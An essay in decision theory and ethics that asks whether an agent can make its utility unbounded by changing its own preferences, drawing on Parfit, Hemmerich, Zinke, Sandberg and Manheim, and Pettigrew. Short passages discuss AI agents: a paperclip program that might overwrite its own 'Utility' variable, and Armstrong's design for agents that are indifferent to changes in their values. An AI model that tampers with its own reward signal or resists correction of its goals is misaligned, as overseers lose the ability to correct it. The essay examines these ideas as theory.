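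In one sense, the argument for unbounded utility succeeds here, because the hedonistic score has no upper bound. But it is hard to say what the agent gains. Each uₖ is bounded because it is constant, and an agent with a constant utility function is indifferent between all outcomes. Moving from u₁ to u₁,₀₀₀ multiplies the score by a thousand but leaves the agent just as indifferent. Anyone who claims that the larger score represents a real improvement has to explain what the numbers measure and why a unit under one function is worth as much as a unit under another.

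### Does the reply beg the question?

A critic might say that the ceiling proof assumes its conclusion. Any change of preferences looks limited if the agent scores it by its old, bounded function, and the critic might ask why the agent should use that function when it will no longer have it.

The forum discussion *Is it rational to modify one's utility function* begins with the problem of whether rationality forbids changes that lower expected utility by the current function, or recommends any change to a function that would yield more utility. The opening post gives an example for each side. Gandhi would not take a pill that made him want to murder people, but we often think unhappy people should change their psychology and goals to become happier.

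Current-function evaluation can account for both examples. Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered, so he refuses the pill. An unhappy person usually wants to be happier, and so already has a reason to change. Under future-function evaluation, however, Gandhi should take the pill if murderous wishes were easier to fulfil than his present ones and we measured fulfilment on some common scale.

One commenter in the discussion defends the usual view with the example of another paperclip machine, which refuses to value staples as well because the two goals would compete for steel and time. This example will not persuade the critic, because it assumes from the start that only paperclips count.

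A better reply is that the claim that U is bounded only describes which gambles the agent now prefers. It does not require showing that the agent ought to trust its current function or that its successor would be wrong to disagree. An agent that would accept a change for the sake of large values of U′ is not choosing by expected U, so it violates the proof's second assumption.

Another exchange in the forum discussion shows how easily the two meanings of "utility" are confused. A participant describes a program that stores the number of paperclips in a variable called "Utility" and takes whichever action would maximise the variable, and asks whether it would edit its own code. The reply is that utility is the agent's actual goal, not a variable in its program. Both kinds of machine seem possible. A machine whose goal is paperclips has no use for a false number in the variable. If the goal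 is instead to maximise the variable, the machine would write a huge number there, but then its utility function, in the modern sense, was about the variable from the start.

The critic has a stronger case on the separate question of whether it is rational for an agent to rely on its current preferences. The philosophical paper *Persons and Preferences* argues that an agent's current preferences can justify an aversion to an act only if it is rational to go on having those preferences. An agent cannot establish this by pointing out that, by its current preferences, it prefers to keep them. The standard axioms of expected utility do not settle the question either, because they require an agent's preferences to be coherent at a given time but place no special value on keeping them.

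But the paper's own proposal offers little help to someone who wants to escape a bound. The proposal is that people should revise their preferences when they see that doing so would achieve what they originally wanted. The original preferences are therefore still the test. The agent with ten units would fail it, because adopting U′ would almost certainly make it lose the units it wants to keep.

Future-function evaluation also relies on a fixed standard of its own. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a hedonistic agent may replace its utility function at every step, but the rule by which it scores its plans never changes. Suppose such a rule uses a common scale and ranks all gambles by an expected score, which we can call V. Then V is the utility function that describes the agent's choices. If all the functions it might adopt share a ceiling, as in the paper, V is bounded. If they do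 not, and the agent can obtain arbitrarily high scores from them, V is unbounded before the agent has changed anything. So a consistent future-function evaluator doesn't turn a bounded function into an unbounded one. (Someone who now cares whether her later wishes come true, whatever they turn out to be, is in a similar position, because that concern is already among her present preferences.)

An agent could instead be indifferent to a change of values, as Armstrong (2015) describes in *Motivated Value Selection*. It acts only to maximise one utility function before the change and another afterwards, and it gains no utility from causing or preventing the switch. Such an agent would not resist a programmer who replaced its bounded function with an unbounded one, but it would also have no motive to seek the replacement or to repeatedly raise its bound. Armstrong limits the indifference to changes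 that the agent's designers have programmed it to accept. How an artificial agent treats changes to its own goals therefore depends partly on its design.

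## When utility means satisfaction

The argument about changing preferences is most likely to succeed for an agent that values only its own welfare and whose welfare consists in having its preferences satisfied. If the agent also counts every unit of satisfaction equally, the argument's first premise is true, and the agent's utility has an upper bound only if satisfaction has one.

### Desires and the sum of their fulfilment

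Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts philosophers' competing views of what makes a life go well for the person living it into three kinds: the best life is the happiest one, the one that best fulfils the person's desires, or the one with the most of certain good things, such as knowledge, whether or not the person wants them. The argument depends on a view of the second kind, called a desire-fulfilment or preference-satisfaction theory.

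On such a theory, a desire is fulfilled when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not she knows it. Someone who wants not to be deceived is worse off if her friends deceive her, even if she never finds out. So an agent could not raise its welfare just by feeding itself false reports of success. Most versions leave out some desires. Parfit imagines wanting a sick stranger to recover and never learning that the stranger did. He finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life better, and he prefers a theory that considers only desires about one's own life. Greaves and Lederman list a similar objection, that the preferences behind a gift to charity don't seem to concern the giver's own well-being.

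A summative theory, as Parfit calls it, adds a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one, in proportion to the desire's strength. Acquiring a new desire and fulfilling it therefore increases the sum.

In Parfit's best-known objection to this view, he offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which he will always supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now. You would rather not become an addict, and you will always mildly regret it. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the regret a strength of 3, the drug adds 7 units of satisfaction a day, or 2,555 a year. A drug that produced a desire of strength 100 would add 97 a day. With a large enough supply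 of ever stronger drugs, your welfare on this view would have no limit.

This is a small version of the argument for unbounded utility, and Parfit thinks its conclusion is plainly wrong, because the addict gains nothing. He considers ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. But someone in great pain would rather not have her strong desire to be out of it, so this rule would imply that the pain is not bad for her. He prefers what he calls global theories, which count only preferences about one's life as a whole or about some whole part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, both before and after becoming an addict, so on these theories the drug makes your life worse.

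Parfit also compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is always barely worth living. If each drab day adds a little to the sum, enough of them must outweigh the fifty years. He denies that the long life would be better and expects that he would globally prefer the short one whichever he lived. This preference limits the utility of drab years, since no number of them is worth as much as the fifty superb ones. Utility in general could still be unbounded, because someone with this preference could value additional superb years without limit.

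### Arneson's pill and Rawls's bare persons

The addict's case may be so persuasive because the new desires seem worthless. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the example so that the pill gives him a passion for learning about the world instead. It also stipulates that he would do very well without the pill, that he would have no illusions after taking it, and that his gain in lifetime well-being, including preference satisfaction, would exceed any loss from abandoning his old desires.

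If total satisfaction is all that matters for his welfare, he would be better off taking the pill. John Rawls objected in 1982 that theories with this sort of implication treat people as what he called bare persons, ready to take up any new aims, "and even to abandon attachments and loyalties", if doing so promises greater overall satisfaction.

The essay allows that Arneson may care more about his well-being as such than about Sam and philosophy, in which case he has good reason to take the pill. But if he would rather keep his attachments, then according to the essay the pill would be worse for him, however much satisfaction it brought.

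The argument for unbounded utility needs a bare person, an agent whose utility is simply its satisfaction. An agent that values its marriage for its own sake is not a bare person, because it will not give up the marriage for an equal or slightly larger amount of satisfaction from something else. Perhaps no human being is a bare person, but it seems possible to build an agent that is one.

### Changing preferences to fit the world

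Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* examines the same possibility for preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. If Ann prefers an apple to the banana she has, we can give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. As stated, the theory gives no reason to favour either method.

Zinke argues that changing a preference is sometimes right. Ann, now a teenager, longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting, sports or perhaps punk music. Later, she wants a honeymoon in the mountains while her husband wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. Since they can't satisfy both preferences, it makes sense to try to change one.

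An obvious objection is that people also have preferences about their preferences. Ann may want nobody to interfere with her wish to be a pop star. Zinke replies that one should then change this preference first, so that the later change frustrates nothing. (Removing a preference that nobody interfere with that very preference would still frustrate it, but new satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh this.) The reply would also work for an agent that rewrites itself. A wish to keep its present goals would not prevent greater satisfaction for long, because the agent could delete the wish along with the goals.

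Zinke thinks a second objection shows that the theory is missing something. It involves a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all the unsatisfied preferences of the person connected to it and gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she passionately wants it to be even. Connecting everyone would make total satisfaction as high as it can be, so the theory implies that everyone ought to be connected. This seems wrong to many people, and often to Zinke.

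The machine shows that the argument for unbounded utility requires little power over the outside world. An agent that can choose what to want can satisfy its new preferences by wanting things to be as they already are. But Zinke's machine works with preferences of some maximum strength. If both the strength and the number of an agent's preferences are limited, its satisfaction is bounded.

Zinke considers adding a rule to the theory: satisfy people's existing preferences first, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. An agent that followed this rule would have no reason to seek new preferences once it had satisfied its old ones. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. The natural reasons for it concern autonomy, or a person's authorship of her own preferences, which the theory values only as things people happen to prefer.

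### Four ways to add up desires

A preference-satisfaction theory need not use a simple sum. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, compares four rules. For simplicity, suppose that each desire is either satisfied or frustrated, and leave aversions aside. Let S be the total strength of a person's satisfied desires and F the total strength of her frustrated ones. Her welfare is then:

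- **Totalism:** S
- **Proportionalism:** S / (S + F)
- **Differentialism:** S − F
- **Anti-frustrationism:** −F

Parfit's addiction case uses differentialism. The next table shows the effect of two changes to the desires of a person who starts with an S of 8 and an F of 2.

| | Totalism | Proportionalism | Differentialism | Anti-frustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 0.8 | 6 | −2 |
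| After adding a satisfied desire of strength 90 | 98 | 0.98 | 96 | −2 |
| After deleting the frustrated desires instead | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Highest possible welfare | no limit | 1 | no limit | 0 |

So even if utility is satisfaction, changing its preferences lets an agent exceed every bound only under totalism or differentialism. Under proportionalism, new satisfied desires help by making frustrated ones a smaller share of the total, so an agent with no frustrated desires cannot improve its position.

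Hemmerich's main objection, which applies to every rule except anti-frustrationism, is that people can become better off just by forming desires that are already satisfied. Gertrude, who is 80, forms the desire to live past 70. Under totalism and differentialism, her welfare rises at once by the full strength of the desire, and it rises again when she forms the desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. Under proportionalism, it rises unless she already has a perfect score. This happens even if she doesn't feel glad or grateful about her age, a feeling that might be good for her in its own right. Someone with no interest in arithmetic would also be better off for acquiring the desire that 396 + 575 equal 971. Parfit's global theories do not avoid the problem, since a desire to live past 70 is a desire about one's life as a whole.

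An agent that could edit its own desires could therefore gain welfare without limit from arithmetic. It could want 1 + 1 to equal 2, then 2 + 2 to equal 4, and so on, with no effort beyond the editing. A defender of the argument could accept this, but the more satisfaction grows this way, the harder it is to believe that such satisfaction is what makes a life good.

### When a new satisfied preference adds nothing

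*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige, 1998) introduced anti-frustrationism, the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is only as good as having no preference. Peter Singer once tentatively suggested a similar view and compared it to a ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debt, and satisfying it only cancels that debt, so there is no net gain.

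On this view, utility is highest when the agent is fully satisfied, and that maximum is the same whatever the agent prefers. An agent with frustrated desires could still gain by changing itself, since deleting a frustrated desire is as good as fulfilling it. But once it has no frustrated desires, no new preference can raise its utility. If its frustration, F, is 2, the agent can never gain more than 2 units. It would therefore rather halve its frustration for certain than take a gamble with less than an even chance of removing all of it, and offering a larger prize would not change this.

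Utility has no corresponding lower bound. An agent could acquire any number of frustrated desires, so a threat to give it enough of them could outweigh everything else it cares about.

Hemmerich rejects anti-frustrationism for several reasons. In one example, Beth is in prison and longs to be free, though her life inside is otherwise no more frustrating than life outside would be. She could probably escape through a tunnel, or she could take a pill that is certain to end her desire for freedom. If only her own welfare matters, anti-frustrationism implies that she should take the pill, because the tunnel might fail. Another problem is that a life with a single frustrated wish has negative welfare and so seems not worth living. Singer considered lowering the zero point, which amounts to adding a constant L to everyone's welfare, but admitted that this looked ad hoc. The constant would move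 the ceiling from 0 to L without changing any choice between gambles.

Depression is a problem for every rule with a ceiling. Hemmerich describes Anna, who is depressed and has lost all her desires except the desire to lie in bed all day, which she satisfies. Anti-frustrationism and proportionalism give her the highest possible welfare. Totalism and differentialism give her only a little, which is much more plausible. Hemmerich suspects that any new rule will either give the wrong result in some case like Anna's or count Gertrude's idle desires as gains. If that is right, rules with and without a ceiling both have implausible consequences, and choosing between them doesn't settle whether satisfaction is bounded.

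A related view explains what is wrong with Arneson's pill. The essay on replaceability favours what it calls preference-affecting views, on which we have reason to satisfy preferences but no reason to create new ones that will be satisfied. On these views, Arneson's frustrated attachments to Sam and philosophy count against the pill, and his new pleasures in reading cannot simply outweigh them.

### Comparing satisfaction before and after a change

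Every rule in the table assumes that we can count desires and measure their strengths. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* compares a gardener who has few preferences and satisfies most of them with a professional who has many more and satisfies a smaller share. Suppose the gardener satisfies 18 of 20 and the professional 140 of 200. The gardener has the higher ratio, 0.9 against 0.7, but the professional has the higher net total, 80 against 16. The article criticizes utility theory for providing no way to decide which life is better, or even how to count preferences. For example, a wish for a good dinner could count as one preference or as one for each course.

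Parfit says the choice of unit doesn't affect a sum of desire-fulfilment, as long as we can compare the strengths of different desires. That is true if the same unit applies throughout, but the utility functions before and after a change of preferences share no unit. We need a scale that covers both functions to claim that satisfaction has doubled.

One attempt to build such a scale goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Adler (2014) explains in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* that Harsanyi supposed a spectator could rank possible lives by putting herself in the place of the people who live them. These rankings, now known as extended preferences, apply to being a certain person in a certain situation with certain tastes and values, not just to being rich or poor.

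In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve applies the idea to changes within one life. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would acquire a banker's preferences and then succeed in banking. By Paul's current preferences, the best life is that of a successful artist who cares about art, and the worst is that of a struggling artist with a banker's preferences. Voorhoeve gives these lives the values 1 and 0. The value of any other life is the probability p at which Paul would be indifferent between that life and a gamble that gives him the best life with probability p and the worst life otherwise. Suppose his present life gets 0.8 and life as a successful, contented banker gets 0.3.

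If he did become a banker, he might come to regard that life as the best possible, with a value of 1. The change raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1 if each life is judged by the preferences he would have in it, but lowers it to 0.3 if both lives are judged by his present preferences. Voorhoeve argues that neither method is satisfactory, because the first neglects Paul's present interest in what he will come to value and the second judges the later Paul by values he no longer holds.

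The method makes some strong assumptions. Paul must be able to compare lives in which he has quite different values, and there must be a best life and a worst one. Voorhoeve assumes that all the utility functions are bounded above and below, to avoid the paradoxes of infinite utility. Boundedness is not enough for the scaling, because an asymptotic function such as 1 − 2^(−n) is bounded but has no best outcome to receive the value 1.

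The scale also assumes that the best life has the same value for everyone. If Paul turned himself into a being with much richer desires and fulfilled them all, his new life would still score 1. Because the scale cannot register an increase in capacity, the argument for unbounded utility would fail because of how Voorhoeve chose the units, but that choice does not show that larger capacities are worthless.

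We could instead count curing a mild headache as one unit for both the artist and the banker. Suppose the distance from worst life to best is 1,000 headaches for the artist and 5,000 for the banker. Becoming a banker would then multiply Paul's capacity by five. But this assumes that headaches matter equally to the two. Perhaps the banker's life matters to him no more than the artist's does to the artist, and he cares only a fifth as much about headaches as the artist does. The banker would make the same choices in either case, so we cannot learn which is true from his choices among gambles.

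Voorhoeve also describes a case in which the difficulty does not arise. A hedonist plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by then her tastes have changed and she prefers steak. Both before and after the change, she ranks every combination of meal and taste by the pleasure it gives her. These extended preferences stay the same when her tastes change, so they can serve as a standard for all four combinations.

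An agent that values satisfaction itself could be like this hedonist. It would need a measure of satisfaction that stayed the same as its particular desires changed. Its extended preferences would then supply the common scale, and if it valued satisfaction without limit, its utility would be unbounded from the start. Voorhoeve doubts that this is an attractive way to live. Someone who ranks her possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them cannot be committed to a cause, a friend or a partner, because commitment involves wanting to go on caring.

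### Limits set by physics

Suppose satisfaction can be measured on a common scale and each newly satisfied desire adds to the total. The agent would still need matter and energy to store its desires. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that the value our decisions can create is finite unless physicists are badly wrong about certain things.

Their first reason is that we can reach only a finite amount of matter. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so most galaxies are receding too fast for us to reach, even at the speed of light. Sandberg and Manheim put the limit of the reachable universe at 14.5 billion light-years, compared with 46.5 billion for the observable universe. The reachable matter is finite if w, the ratio of pressure to energy density for whatever dominates the expansion, stays below −1/3, and they cite a measured value of −0.98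 ± 0.06. The available time is also finite, because under current theories matter eventually decays and leaves isolated particles that can't support life or computation.

Their second reason is that a finite region with finite energy can store only finite information. They take the limit to be 10^66 bits per cubic centimetre, which gives 10^134 bits for the roughly 10^68 cubic centimetres of the Milky Way. This estimate is very generous, because the limit they start from grows with a region's surface area, not its volume. Using a tighter formula based on energy and radius, they get 2.5 × 10^106 bits for the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10^121 for the whole reachable universe.

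Sandberg and Manheim mention one agent that would care about these numbers directly, an AI that has come to value only the size of a number stored in its own memory. With 10^134 bits, the largest number it could write out in full has about 3 × 10^133 digits. A more compact notation could express larger numbers, but 10^134 bits can distinguish at most 2^(10^134) values in any notation. A tower of exponents with only five threes is larger than 2^(10^134), and the number of people the stranger threatens in Yudkowsky's version of the mugging is larger still.

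Inferring finite value from finite physics is harder. If the reachable universe has finitely many possible states, some state is best, and it is only finitely many steps above the worst. But a ranking doesn't specify how large the steps are. Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that choices under uncertainty require utilities with meaningful distances between them, and that an agent willing to accept arbitrarily small chances of a prize must give that prize an arbitrarily large utility. They therefore argue that sufficiently small probabilities are irrelevant to rational choice.

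Sandberg and Manheim give the example of Robert, who prefers a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion to a certain dollar. If he wins, his bank balance, his friends and the newspapers might together provide evidence of 10^50 to 1. He should still be almost certain that he has not won, because winning was so improbable to begin with. They find it absurd to choose an outcome that one could never believe had happened. They conclude that an agent should ignore any probability too low for any possible evidence to overcome, and they place that limit, generously, at odds of about one in e^(10^123).

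But people often care about things they will never find out about. Parfit imagines an exile who wants to have been a good parent and can never find out how his children's lives go. On the theory Parfit describes, it is still bad for him if their lives go badly because of his mistakes. Robert could similarly want the money to reach his children even if he could never believe that it had. Even if the rule works, it limits the probabilities an agent takes into account, not how much the agent values any outcome.

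### Can a finite brain value things without limit?

Sandberg and Manheim also argue from the agent's finite size. Comparing two outcomes requires a physical process, and a brain can represent only finitely many values. Neuroscience might seem to support a much lower limit, since the chemical signals involved in pleasure and desire saturate well before the brain runs out of states.

A limited signal can still guide unlimited preferences. Suppose an agent's pleasure rises briefly whenever its situation improves and then returns to normal. The step from ten happy years to eleven could produce the same brief rise as the step from a million to a million and one. The signal would never exceed its maximum, but the agent would get a rise from every further improvement. The agent also does not need to store a separate number for every outcome. A simple rule such as "twice as many years is worth twice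 as much" fits in a small brain and puts no upper limit on value.

Sandberg and Manheim could answer that the child will never add two numbers with 10^134 digits, and that any agent will make only finitely many choices. Any finite set of choices is compatible with both a bounded and an unbounded utility function. The dispute is therefore partly about what it means to have a preference. A finite agent cannot have an unbounded utility function if its preferences include only the comparisons it could physically make, but it can if they also include what its way of choosing implies for cases too large for it to consider. Decision theorists usually assume preferences over all gambles, including many that nobody will ever face, which favours the second reading.

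### What can happen and what an agent prefers

On that reading, what is physically possible can limit an agent's utility even if its preferences set no limit. Take an agent whose utility is the number of happy people. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the Milky Way has enough mass for about 4 × 10^40 human bodies, if we ignore the need for air, food and everything else. If no larger population were possible, the agent's utility would never exceed 4 × 10^40. It would still give up one happy person for certain in return for a one-in-10^40 chance of reaching that maximum. If the galaxy had twice the mass, the agent's highest possible utility would double, but its preferences would be the same.

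The distinction matters in practice because nobody is certain about physics. Suppose the same agent assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to an undiscovered loophole that would allow 10^60 happy people. The loophole has an expected value of 10^51 people, far more than a guaranteed full galaxy. If the agent can also imagine loopholes that allow larger and larger populations, without limit, its utility has no ceiling over the outcomes it considers possible. Its expected utility may be finite or infinite, depending on how quickly its probabilities fall as the populations grow.

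Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot rule out such loopholes. They point out that new theories usually refine old ones, and that physicists have tended to find stricter limits over time. These are good reasons to give the loopholes a low probability, but a low probability is not enough for an agent with unbounded utility. They concede that any chance of being wrong would make expected value infinite, if being wrong meant that infinite value was possible.

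They also question whether an agent should be neutral about risk here. An agent can often justify a risky bet because it will face many similar ones and the results will average out, but a bet on the laws of physics can't be repeated or hedged. This may be a good reason for caution. However, the argument for unbounded utility assumed that the agent ranks gambles by expected satisfaction, and an agent that follows this advice no longer does. An agent with bounded utility can still rank gambles by expected utility, because a remote chance that the physicists are wrong has little effect on its rankings.

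## Giving weight to preferences the agent may come to have

An agent that judges everything by one bounded utility function has no reason to change its preferences to pursue unlimited gains. But many people who expect their values to change feel that their later values should count for something now. If a bounded agent gives even a little weight to an unbounded utility function that it might later have, it can choose as an unbounded agent would, even before its preferences change.

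### A weighted sum of selves

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, imagines saying of someone after his death that he lived most prudently, because he always coordinated his past, present and future desires and satisfied them as well as he could. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, turns a similar ideal into a formula. Suppose an act leads to a state s, in which a person has the utility functions U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on at successive times. The value of the state is

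V(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + α₃U₃(s) + …,

where the weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person should choose the act with the highest expected V, using her present beliefs for the probabilities.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She gives the police job a utility of 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and give that job a utility of 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. Suppose she ignores her past self and gives her future self a weight of w. The police job is then worth 3(1 − w) + 10w, which is more than the conservation job's 5 if w is greater than 2/7. If police work would instead make her value the job at 1,000, a weight of just over 0.002 would be enough.

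So a small weight can matter a great deal if the later utilities are large. Let the present self have a function B that stays between 0 and 1, and let the future self have L(n) = n, where n is the number of units of some good and both functions use the same scale. The value of n units is

(1 − w)B(n) + wn.

Since B is never negative, this is at least wn, and it passes any number K once n is greater than K/w. The weighted sum is therefore unbounded for every w above zero. The same holds with more than two selves, unless another self's function falls fast enough to offset the rise in L. (A self with utility −n and the same weight would cancel it exactly.)

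The agent discussed earlier, with 10 units and the utility function 1 − 2^(−n), would never swap its units for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a larger prize. Suppose it knows that it will later have the utility function n, whatever it does, and gives that function a weight of 0.01. Keeping the 10 units is now worth about 1.09, and the agent will accept the swap if the prize is more than about 109,000 units. Lowering the weight to one in a million only raises the required prize to about a billion units.

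The weighted sum can be unbounded even if each future function is bounded. Suppose the agent can give itself the function k(1 − 2^(−n)) for any k, again on the shared scale. Each of these functions is bounded by k, but with a fixed weight of 0.01 the future self's preferences can contribute as much as 0.01k to the sum, and k has no limit. The conclusion of the original argument about repeatedly raising one's bound therefore follows here. But the change of preferences doesn't remove a bound, because the weighted sum that guides the agent's choices never had one.

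### Uncertainty about one's own utility function

The same formula arises if an agent is unsure what its utility function is now. In January 2008, a commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Trust in Bayes* pointed out that people can't discover their utility functions by introspection. The commenter asked whether someone who isn't absolutely certain that their utility is bounded should assume that it isn't, since much more is at stake if it is unbounded.

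Suppose the agent has a credence, or degree of confidence, of q that its utility function is L, and otherwise believes that it is B. If it treats this like any other uncertainty, it will maximise the expected value of

(1 − q)B + qL.

Here q corresponds to the weight given to the future self. But Aneri's present and future selves may both exist, while at most one of the agent's hypotheses about its present utility function is true.

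Let q, the weight on L, be one in a million, let B lie between 0 and 1, and let L(n) = n. L then contributes only 0.00001 for ten units, but it contributes 1 for a million units, which is the most B could contribute, and 1,000 for a billion. An agent that is 99.9999% sure its utility is bounded will therefore choose almost entirely by L when the stakes are high enough. Suppose someone offers it a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^16 units in exchange for all the utility it has under B. The prize adds 10^−9 × 10^−6 × 10^16 = 10 to the expected value and the loss subtracts about 1, so the agent accepts.

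On this approach, the answer to the commenter's question is yes for sufficiently large prizes. For everyday choices it may make no difference. One participant in the discussion reported that switching from believing utility is unbounded to believing it is probably bounded did not change how they lived. We should expect this if the two utility functions rank ordinary options the same way and differ only on enormous prizes.

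The calculation needs an agent that acts on its beliefs about its utility function. If the agent's settled preferences among gambles already fit B but it doesn't know this, it would go against those preferences by following the formula. If its settled preferences instead fit the formula, its utility function in the modern sense is (1 − q)B + qL, which is certainly unbounded. The commenter's claim that "much more" is at stake also assumes that we can compare a unit of L with a unit of B.

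### Putting rival functions on one scale

As with any two utility functions, the units of L and B are arbitrary until something fixes a common scale. If we wrote L as n/10^12 and kept q at one in a million, an n of one billion would add only a billionth to the sum. But changing the scale can only postpone the problem, because L can still outweigh everything in B once n passes 10^18.

Pettigrew takes utilities to measure how strongly someone desires things, and choices among gambles to be evidence of that strength, not its definition. This makes it meaningful to say that a later self wants something more strongly than an earlier self did, though it is hard to find out how much more.

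One method, which Jacob Ross proposed in 2006 for comparing moral theories, is to find two outcomes on whose values the rival functions agree. Suppose B(n) is 1 − 2^(−n), and the agent is confident that B and L agree about zero units and about one unit. Then L(n) must be n/2. If they agree about zero and ten units instead, L(n) is about n/10. Pettigrew doubts that the method works for changes of value, because a large change affects nearly every complete outcome. Even if Aneri says that chocolate ice cream matters to her as much as ever, eating it as a police officer is a better outcome for her than it used to be, because she now values the rest of that life more.

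Pettigrew's own method is to compare a change in how much someone values one outcome with a gap between two outcomes on her old scale. If Aneri used to rate police work at 3, and its value to her has risen by as much as the gap between two lives she used to rate at 3 and 10, she now rates it at 10 on that scale. Two such comparisons fix the unit and the zero point of her new utility function. The zero point matters because Aneri will have the police officer's values only if she joins the police. Adding 5 to all the utilities she would have as a police officer would raise the value of joining but leave the value of the conservation job unchanged.

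This method requires difficult judgements, since a person has to compare feelings she has now with feelings she has never had. It also doesn't restore a bound, because two comparisons about modest outcomes are enough to place L on B's scale, and L's own preferences among gambles then determine how far it rises.

### Scaling by range or variance

Another approach is to give every function the same total influence. The zero-one rule does this by setting each function's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, as Voorhoeve did with Paul's possible lives. If both functions lie between 0 and 1, a function with a weight of one in a million can change the sum by at most a millionth.

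But we cannot apply the rule to L, because L has no upper limit to set at 1. We could consider only outcomes with up to N units and divide L by N. A billion units would then have a scaled utility of 0.001 if N is 10^12, and of 0.000001 if N is 10^15. As N grows, the scaled utility of any given outcome shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the agent ignores L completely, even when choosing between one unit and two. Fixing N avoids this, but then the agent's choices depend on which N we choose.

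Pettigrew objects to the rule even for bounded functions. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrifying lives. Each new worst outcome takes the value 0 and raises the utility of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. It seems wrong that Michael could make his ice cream more valuable by imagining new kinds of torture.

Scaling by variance can work for some unbounded functions. It starts with a probability distribution over outcomes and divides each function by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average. Suppose the possible outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and so on units, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Then:

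| Function | Variance | Standard deviation | Highest value after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^(−n) | 0.032 | 0.178 | 5.61 |
| n | 2 | 1.414 | no limit |

Before scaling, a function L with a credence of one in a million could outweigh all of B once n passed a million. After scaling, n has to pass about 7.9 million. The agent becomes somewhat more cautious, but its utility is still unbounded, because dividing an unbounded function by a fixed number doesn't bound it.

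The result also depends on the distribution. The method fails if the prizes are those of the St Petersburg game, paid in units instead of dollars, because L then has infinite variance. Every unbounded function has infinite variance on some distribution. If an agent used its own beliefs as the distribution, it would have to rescale its functions whenever it learned more about which outcomes were likely, even if it learned nothing about what it wanted.

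### Weights that shrink

Pettigrew also objects to equal weights because the rule would then often require people to change their values to suit their circumstances. Suppose someone with one past, one present and one future self lives in an oppressive society, to which her past and present selves give a utility of 2. She could protest and bring about a better society, to which all three selves would give 6, or she could train herself to like the oppression. If the training would lead her future self to give the oppressive society a utility above 14, the average would exceed 6, and the rule would require her to train herself. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present ones, comparing values only over the outcomes possible in the decision at hand.

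This could limit the influence of extreme future preferences. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can commit 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do so now but knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks the present Fernando should not give way, however strongly the retired Fernando feels. As the later preferences become more extreme, they are stronger but also further from his present ones, so they get less weight, and Pettigrew says that these effects balance out.

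Whether the weights keep the sum bounded depends on how fast they fall as utility rises. If a future self that gives an outcome a utility of x has a weight of 1/(1 + x) in that outcome, it contributes x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1. With a weight of 1/(1 + √x), its contribution still grows without limit. The weight must also be able to vary from one outcome to another. If a single weight applies to the whole of L, any positive weight leaves the sum unbounded, and a weight of zero removes L from the sum.

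Weights that fall fast enough to restore a bound also distort what the future self wants. By L, an even chance of 3 units is better than 1 unit for certain, since its expected utility is 1.5. Weighted by 1/(1 + x), the gamble contributes 0.375 and the certain unit 0.5, so the ranking reverses. The agent also discounts a future self for caring more about something, even if that self has good reason to. Someone who will come to see how badly her society treats its prisoners would now give that insight less weight the more strongly it will move her.

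A further drawback is that weights based on present values change as those values change. A theatregoer might pay for a ticket to one musical in the morning, then pay again in the afternoon to swap it for one she could have had for free at the start. Pettigrew accepts that changing weights can expose people to such losses but denies that this makes them irrational. He argues that no alternative preferences would do better in every decision the theatregoer might face, and that her morning and afternoon selves disagree about which result is better.

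None of this helps an agent that is unsure about its present utility function. The weight it gives L is then its credence that L is that function, and this credence should depend on the evidence. The agent should not lower it because L assigns large utilities, since the size of those utilities is not evidence against L being its function.

### Putting a bound on the combined value

The agent could instead limit the result of combining the functions. A commenter in the forum discussion proposes giving each of the most credible utility functions an equal vote, as a stopgap, and admits the idea is muddled. L would then have no more influence when the prize is a billion units than when it is one. But a vote ignores how much is at stake under each function, so two functions that rate the options almost equally could outvote a third that rates one option far above the others.

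A smoother method is to calculate M = (1 − q)B + qL as before and then maximise the expected value of M/(1 + M), which never reaches 1. This restores a bound, but the agent may then reject a gamble that has a higher expected value under both B and L. For example, let B be 1 − 2^(−n), let L be n, and let q again be one in a million. The agent would choose one unit for certain over a 60% chance of five units and a 40% chance of nothing.

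| | One unit for certain | 60% chance of five units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected B | 0.5 | 0.581 |
| Expected L | 1 | 3 |
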